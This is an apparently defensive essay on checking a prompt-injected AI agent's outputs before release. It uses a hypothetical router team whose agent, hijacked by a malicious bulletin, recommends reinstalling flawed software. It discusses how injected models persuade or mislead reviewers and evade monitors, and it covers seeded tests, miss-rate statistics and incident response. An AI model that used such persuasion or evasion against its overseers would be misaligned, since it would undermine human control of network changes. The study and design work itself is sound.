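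An engineer who has time to check only two of the five statements, and picks them at random, would find the false one 40% of the time. It is much better to start with the statement that would reverse the recommendation if it were false. The engineer can identify it from the recommended action alone, since going back to an older version makes sense only if the newer one is worse. The amount of space the agent gives each statement doesn't show which to check first, because an injected model could write at length about the true ones.

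The source must be one that neither the enclave nor the attacker can write to. The enclave can't post on a public internet forum, but the attacker can, so three forum posts about a flaw in version 4.3 might all come from the person who wrote the bulletin. The maker's website, reached at an address from the team's own records, is a much better source. An attacker could break into the website, but would then have to deceive the maker's other customers or avoid their notice.

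Fetching facts separately is the most useful defence against misstated evidence, and its main drawback is the time it takes. For a short record with fixed fields, a program on the operations network can look up the maker's notice and show it next to the proposed change. For a page of free text, the engineer first has to work out which facts matter. Sometimes no trusted source exists yet, so the change has to wait.

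### Limiting what the model can tell the reviewer

The team could also remove the agent's explanation from the engineer's screen. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, explanations accounted for about 30% of the combined effect of a false verdict and its explanation. If release review works similarly, an engineer who sees only "reinstall version 4.2" may still assume there is a good reason for it. Hiding the explanation therefore helps most if the engineer has the maker's notice to read instead.

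Hiding the explanation from everyone would also throw away evidence. In the competition, more than half of the harmful actions by the more robust models failed the concealment test, so a careful reader of their responses might have noticed something. The team can keep this evidence by giving the explanation to a separate checker, either a person or a classifier, that can hold the output but not approve it. If the explanation deceives the checker, the engineer's decision is no worse than it would have been without the checker.

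A fixed report template leaves an agent less room to argue. It might have one line each for the affected version, the proposed action and the source to consult, with no space for general advice. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues gives some support for a length limit. Their AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. But it was still as persuasive as they were, and they moved opinion by almost 10 points. A short report can also contain an important false statement. Templates leave no room for some unexpected findings, which an agent can report only by asking an engineer to read the original bulletin.

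The engineer should not be able to question the agent either. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single 200-word message moved opinion by 6.1 points with one model and 6.9 with another, while a conversation moved it by about three points more in each case. A conversation also lets an injected model adapt its answers to the reviewer's doubts, and it opens another path into the enclave. Without one, the engineer can't clear up a simple ambiguity, but the analyst who owns the task can often do that, or can give the question to a fresh agent that has not read the bulletin. Banning conversation is worth the delay for recommendations that change the network.

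A second reviewer who sees only the action gives some protection against a persuasive page. This reviewer gets the exact command, the state of the network and the maker's notice, but not the agent's text or the first engineer's decision. In the earlier calculation, two reviewers who saw the same misleading verdict both missed about 16 of the 73 injected outputs in a year. Suppose a persuasive page has the same effect on the first reviewer as that verdict, so the first reviewer alone misses 30%, and the second, with less context, misses 25%. If their errors are independent, both miss 7.5%, or between five and six outputs a year.

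The second reviewer will also reject some good changes because their purpose is unclear, and someone then has to spend time finding trusted evidence for them. The team already requires two people for changes that cannot be undone. It could extend that rule to any change that rests mainly on a page of free text, since free text gives an injected model the most opportunity to persuade a reviewer.

Another AI model can advise the reviewer. Wachowiak and colleagues added a "warden" that read the conversation and privately warned the person about possible manipulation. This cut the success rate of assistants with a hidden goal from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though the warden was the weaker model. Success for honest assistants also fell, by 8.6 percentage points, because some warnings were false. In the file-access task, most of the people misled by a false warning offered the assistant narrower access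 instead of refusing outright, which is a fairly minor mistake.

On the return channel, though, the text that misleads the engineer could also hijack the adviser. Using a model from another company only partly solves this. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 44 collected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them also worked on each of the other models. The adviser's warnings are useful, but the engineer should not treat the absence of a warning as evidence that the text is safe.

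Training reviewers is also worth trying because it can take little time. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, a session of about 15 minutes reduced the effects of AI persuasion in the situations tested. The study by Jones and colleagues is another reason to show reviewers the outputs they wrongly approved.

### When the reviewer needs an explanation

A serious objection is that a reviewer without an explanation may be unable to judge complex work. An engineer can understand a firewall rule by reading it, but a plan to reroute traffic across 500 routers may look arbitrary without its reasons. Danry and colleagues also found that honest explanations help people reach correct conclusions. But complex work is also where a false explanation is most dangerous. In the study by Fan and colleagues, people's trust in wrong answers was about one point higher on the seven-point scale when the questions were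 hard than when they were easy.

Instead of depending on an explanation from a model that has read the attacker's bulletin, the engineer can get one from a second agent on the operations network that has never seen it. This agent receives the proposed change as a record with fixed fields, along with the maker's notices and the live inventory, and explains what the change would do and whether those sources support it. It can still make mistakes, but the attacker has little chance to influence its explanation. If it finds no support for reinstalling version 4.2, the engineer has good reason to doubt the change.

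Many complex plans also consist of steps that an engineer can check one at a time. The rerouting plan might become twenty changes, each with a stated effect on traffic and a test that would show whether it worked. Checking each step takes longer, and the engineer still has to examine the plan as a whole, because steps that look harmless individually can cause harm together.

If the justification for a plan still depends on reasoning that nobody can check from trusted sources, the engineer can read the agent's explanation for ideas but should not approve the plan based on it. An engineer would then have to design the change independently, which might take days instead of minutes. The team loses much of the agent's value on its hardest problems, but approval would be worthless as a check if no one on the team understood the plan.

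## Testing the release step and acting when it fails

The router team can't learn from ordinary work how many bad outputs its reviewers approve, because a missed one looks like any other approval until it does visible harm. The team has to put seeded test items, which are harmless imitations of bad outputs, in the review queue and measure the miss rate, which is the share of these items that reviewers approve.

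Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose a similar measure for companies where AI monitors screen the work of AI agents and pass a small part of it to people. The measure counts the seeded flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. Outside testers have tested some of the monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind them. Most practical experience with this kind of testing comes from airports.

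### False threats at airport checkpoints

Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projection. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags, and European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

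Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They compared the projection scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projections also caught more real items, so the scores measure a relevant skill. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projections, so a projection score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

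Some projected threat images are probably too easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of the images, and according to Buser and colleagues about a third looked unrealistic.

Seeding may also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted projection compared with airports that had not. In one of their own experiments, students searched for rare letters, and most of the seeded targets were one letter while a few were another. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the frequently seeded letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the second increase could be due to chance. Searching for letters is much simpler than reviewing a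 recommendation, but the result suggests that a team that seeds only leaks might improve its reviewers' attention only to leaks.

Tests can make the people who take them look better at their job than they are. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes covert tests of airport screeners that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran with local staff. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise. The router team should likewise get someone from outside the review group to write and run its tests.

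### Writing the test items

The team needs separate items for each danger, because a reviewer who is good at spotting one may be poor at spotting another:

| Danger | Example of a test item | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | A page that describes an invented exercise in ordinary words, without its codename | The log, which lists the invented exercise's restricted file among those the agent opened |
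| Harmful action | A well-formed record that would turn off a service on which two bases depend | The live state of the network |
| Misleading summary | A page of true statements about a software update, with one false statement about which version has a flaw | The router maker's notice |

The first item goes to the disclosure reviewer and the other two to the engineer. The team should report three separate miss rates instead of an average. If reviewers miss one of ten leaks and nine of ten misleading summaries, the average miss rate of 50% is far from both actual rates.

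A leak item must contain an invented secret, because a real one would leak if a reviewer missed it. The team can write a restricted file about a made-up exercise and store it in the enclave with the usual markings.

Every item also needs a clear right answer, which can be hard to establish. When reviewers judged the risk of 125 agent actions for Turan, their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two specialists with plenty of time should therefore judge each item separately, and the team should drop any item they disagree on.

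Real near misses make good test items too. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend working out the right answer to such cases with enough time and resources, then comparing it with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The difference gives a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers miss because of their workload.

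The team can easily make a test item look genuine by changing one important detail in a real output. It should retire items that nearly everybody catches and re-examine those that nearly everybody misses, as the TSA does with its images, because a very hard item may be unfair. It should also count how often reviewers reject harmless outputs, because someone who rejects everything will catch every test item but make the return channel useless.

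### Keeping the tests harmless and secret

The router team's engineers sign the command they see, so the team can't make its tests safe by changing only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did. Instead, the signing program can sign test items with a separate key that the network controller does not accept. A second program, which holds the list of test items, removes each one from the channel after the reviewer decides. If that program fails, the controller still rejects the command. The team should try both safeguards with a harmless command before the first real test.

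Some test items should enter before the guard, to test the whole return channel. Others should enter after it, to test the reviewers, because an item that the guard stops never reaches them.

Reviewers, like airport screeners, should know that they will be tested, but not when or with which outputs. Test items should arrive at random times and look like the agent's other outputs. Reusing an item is risky because reviewers talk to each other. Two or three people who do no reviewing should keep the list of test items, which auditors will need later to separate test entries from real transfers.

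After a reviewer decides on a test item, the system should reveal that it was a test. In the letter experiments, seeding helped even without feedback, but the rarely seeded letter seemed to benefit only when there was feedback. The reviewer should write down the reason for a rejection before seeing whether the item was a test. Otherwise, people may dismiss strange outputs as "probably another test" and fail to investigate a real attack. Buser and colleagues describe the opposite risk, in which a screener learns that a bag contains no projection and wrongly assumes that it is safe. When a reviewer rejects a real output, the screen should therefore show that it was not a test and that someone must investigate.

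### How many tests are enough

If the true miss rate is *m* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* tests is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit, *u*, is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works well for more than about 20 tests. Reviewers with a perfect score can therefore claim only the following:

| Tests, with no misses | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
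|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One miss in 20 tests raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 14% to about 22%. It takes far fewer tests to show that review is poor than to show that it is good. If reviewers miss eight of ten items, the team can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at least 49%, and it should act on that result without waiting for 290 more tests.

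At 20 seeded items a day, 300 tests take 15 days, or 45 days if the team wants 300 for each of the three dangers. This assumes that people review all 400 outputs each day. If they review only the 40 riskiest, as the team would prefer, 20 seeded items a day would make up a third of their work. Two a day is more reasonable, but then 300 tests of a single danger take 150 days. The team might settle for 60 tests of each danger, which would take 90 days. If reviewers catch all 60 items for a danger, the tests can show that the miss rate for that danger is below about 5%.

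The tests also have to differ from each other, because three hundred items that repeat the same ten ideas mostly measure how well reviewers handle those ten.

Comparing individual reviewers takes longer still. Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison of screeners needed about 100 projections each, while one precise enough for decisions about someone's job needed 481 on average. As scores at the airport rose, the differences between screeners shrank, so even the rough comparison needed 189. A reviewer who misses one item needs to see what they missed, but the miss is not evidence that they are worse than their colleagues.

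### How the tests change the queue

The enclave's 400 daily outputs include 0.4 bad ones on average, or 0.1%. Adding 20 seeded items brings the queue to 420 outputs, of which an average of 20.4, or about 4.9%, are bad or imitate bad ones. This is nearly fifty times the original rate.

The 20 extra items may also help reviewers catch real bad outputs, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. At three minutes each, they add only an hour a day to the original 20 hours.

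But with seeding, the measured miss rate is the rate for reviewers who see a suspicious output several times a day. If the team measured a rate of 10% and then stopped seeding, the rate would probably rise unnoticed. The team therefore has to keep seeding for as long as it relies on the figure.

Even with permanent seeding, the test can overstate how many bad outputs the release step catches. Real bad outputs may be harder to spot than the imitations, and an attacker may use an approach the team has no test item for. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The team can check for overstated results by occasionally bringing in an outside tester with new items, as the TSA did with its contractor. It could also cut the number of seeded items to two a day for a while, which lowers the share of bad items in the full queue to about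 0.6%, and see whether the miss rate rises. That would produce only 14 results a week, so detecting anything but a large change would take months.

### Calculating what several checks miss together

If one check misses a share *m*₁ of bad outputs, and a second check misses a share *m*₂ of those that got past the first, the two together miss

*m*₁ × *m*₂.

If the two checks err independently, *m*₂ is the second check's ordinary miss rate. Two independent reviewers who each miss 86.4%, like Anthropic's testers, together miss 0.864 × 0.864, or about 75%. If they miss the same outputs, they still miss 86.4%.

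Even an ideal pair, in which the second reviewer caught only outputs that the first had missed, would do little better. Each would catch 13.6%, for a total of 27.2%, and the pair would miss 72.8%. Getting the miss rate below 5% would take 21 independent reviewers of this quality. The studies that Becker and colleagues cite also disagree about whether pairing reduces misses of rare targets. The team should give its first reviewer more time and better evidence before paying for a second.

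A person and a machine can make the same mistakes too. In Anthropic's experiment, about 100 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have got past both the classifier and the testers if their errors had been independent. The actual number was 110. Testers approved 95% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 85% of those it blocked, probably because some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

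The difference is small here, but it could be much larger on the return channel, where an attacker can design an output to get past every check. The team can measure the overlap by sending each test item to all the checks, even after one has rejected it, and counting the items that pass every one.

### Warning signs in the logs

Seeded items cover only the dangers the team has thought of. Logs provide more evidence because they record how reviewers handled every real output. The Australian Signals Directorate requires organisations to verify part of their data transfer logs at least monthly, and all of them for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems. The aim is to find people who abuse their transfer privileges and unusual patterns that may come from an attacker.

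The enclave produces about 12,000 outputs a month. A program can compare every signature with the data that crossed the link, which leaves only the exceptions for a person to examine. A monthly check is a minimum, and a slow one. In the running example, about six injected outputs a month reach the return channel, so the team should run the program daily and have it look for the following signs too:

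| Sign | Possible innocent reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer approves nearly 100% of outputs | Nearly all of them are harmless, and a perfect reviewer of all 400 would approve 99.9% | The same reviewer's miss rate on test items |
| Reviews take a few seconds | The outputs are short records | Whether the reviewer opened the evidence, and whether there was time to read it |
| Two reviewers never disagree | The cases were easy | Whether the second could see the first one's decision |
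| Many similar requests arrive at once | A maker has announced a serious flaw | Which outside documents the requests came from |

Agreement between reviewers is especially suspicious in hard cases. Turan's reviewers often disagreed about risk, so if two people agree on every difficult output, they may be approving by habit, or one may be copying the other.

Reid and colleagues also recommend tracking figures such as the age of the queue, approvals per hour and how often reviewers overrule the system, but none of these can show that a review was good. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their coding experiment that neither activity nor confidence is enough to show that a person is really overseeing an agent. For example, a log can show that an engineer had the maker's notice open for two minutes, but not that the engineer compared the version numbers.

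The team can fill part of this gap by picking some completed cases each month and asking reviewers to reconstruct them. Reid and colleagues suggest asking what happened, what evidence people used and where someone could have intervened. An engineer who can't explain a change they approved last week may not have understood it at the time.

Missing data is also a warning sign. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports submitted no projection results in the 2013 fiscal year. On some new X-ray machines, projection had been off for a long time because of incompatible software. A report with no misses is worthless if the tests have stopped running, so the router team needs an alarm for any day when fewer test results arrive than expected.

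### Responding to a bad release

Suppose an engineer approves the misleading recommendation to reinstall version 4.2 on the eleven routers. Two days later, a colleague reads the maker's notice and realises that 4.2 is the flawed version.

The team should first stop the return channel, without waiting to find out what went wrong. Other outputs from the same agent may be waiting for approval, and delaying legitimate ones by an hour usually does little harm. Reid and colleagues advise giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back its actions. A reviewer without that authority would lose critical time finding a manager.

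The router team should practise stopping the channel and time how long it takes, because noticing a problem quickly does not guarantee a quick response. In an incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours.

The team then reverses the action by putting version 4.3 back on the routers. The routers were exposed for two days, so the team also has to look for signs that someone used the flaw to get in. Restoring the software would not necessarily remove an intruder who has since moved to other equipment. If the bad release leaked a secret, the team can only delete the copies it controls and tell the secret's owner, who may be able to replace a key or move the date of an exercise.

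The team then withdraws every unused approval for outputs from the same session, because the hidden instructions may have influenced any of them. Each approval has a single-use number, so the network controller only needs a list of the numbers to refuse.

Different people need to review the approvals that have already taken effect. The most urgent are the other changes from that session, then any output that drew on the same bulletin or came from the same outside source. The team should also recheck what the engineer approved that day, in case the cause was fatigue. If people reviewed 40 outputs on each of the two days, rereading all 80 at 15 minutes each would take 20 hours, which several engineers could finish in a day.

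A larger incident could produce more cases than the team can recheck quickly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of a company with 5,000 flagged cases whose staff review about 50 a week, which would take 100 weeks. Staff could presumably work faster in an emergency, but the team still needs to decide in advance which changes to recheck first, starting with those that could cut off a base or expose the network.

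Meanwhile, the team must rebuild the enclave. Restarting the agent is not enough, because the attacker's instructions may survive in its saved notes, and the agent may have altered the local inventory. The team should save the logs and the bulletin as evidence, then wipe the enclave's systems and reinstall them from copies made before the agent opened the bulletin. If nobody can establish when the compromise began, it is safer to install everything from the original software and reload the inventory from the operations network. The bulletin must stay out of the new enclave's reading queue.

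Before reopening the channel, the team should find out why each check let the output through. In this case the guard had no rule against older software, and the engineer had confirmed four true statements without looking up the fifth. The team can add the missing rule and change the approval form to address the engineer's omission.

Finally, the team should turn the case into several new seeded test items with different equipment and different false statements, since reviewers will remember the original for months. Each weakness also needs a deadline and a named person to fix it. The TSA's covert tests identified nine security vulnerabilities from 2015 on, and by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of them. GAO recommended time frames and milestones, and the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, added them to its process, along with an owner for each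 vulnerability. On the router team, the person responsible for a weakness should close the case only after reviewers have caught enough of the new items to show that the fix works.
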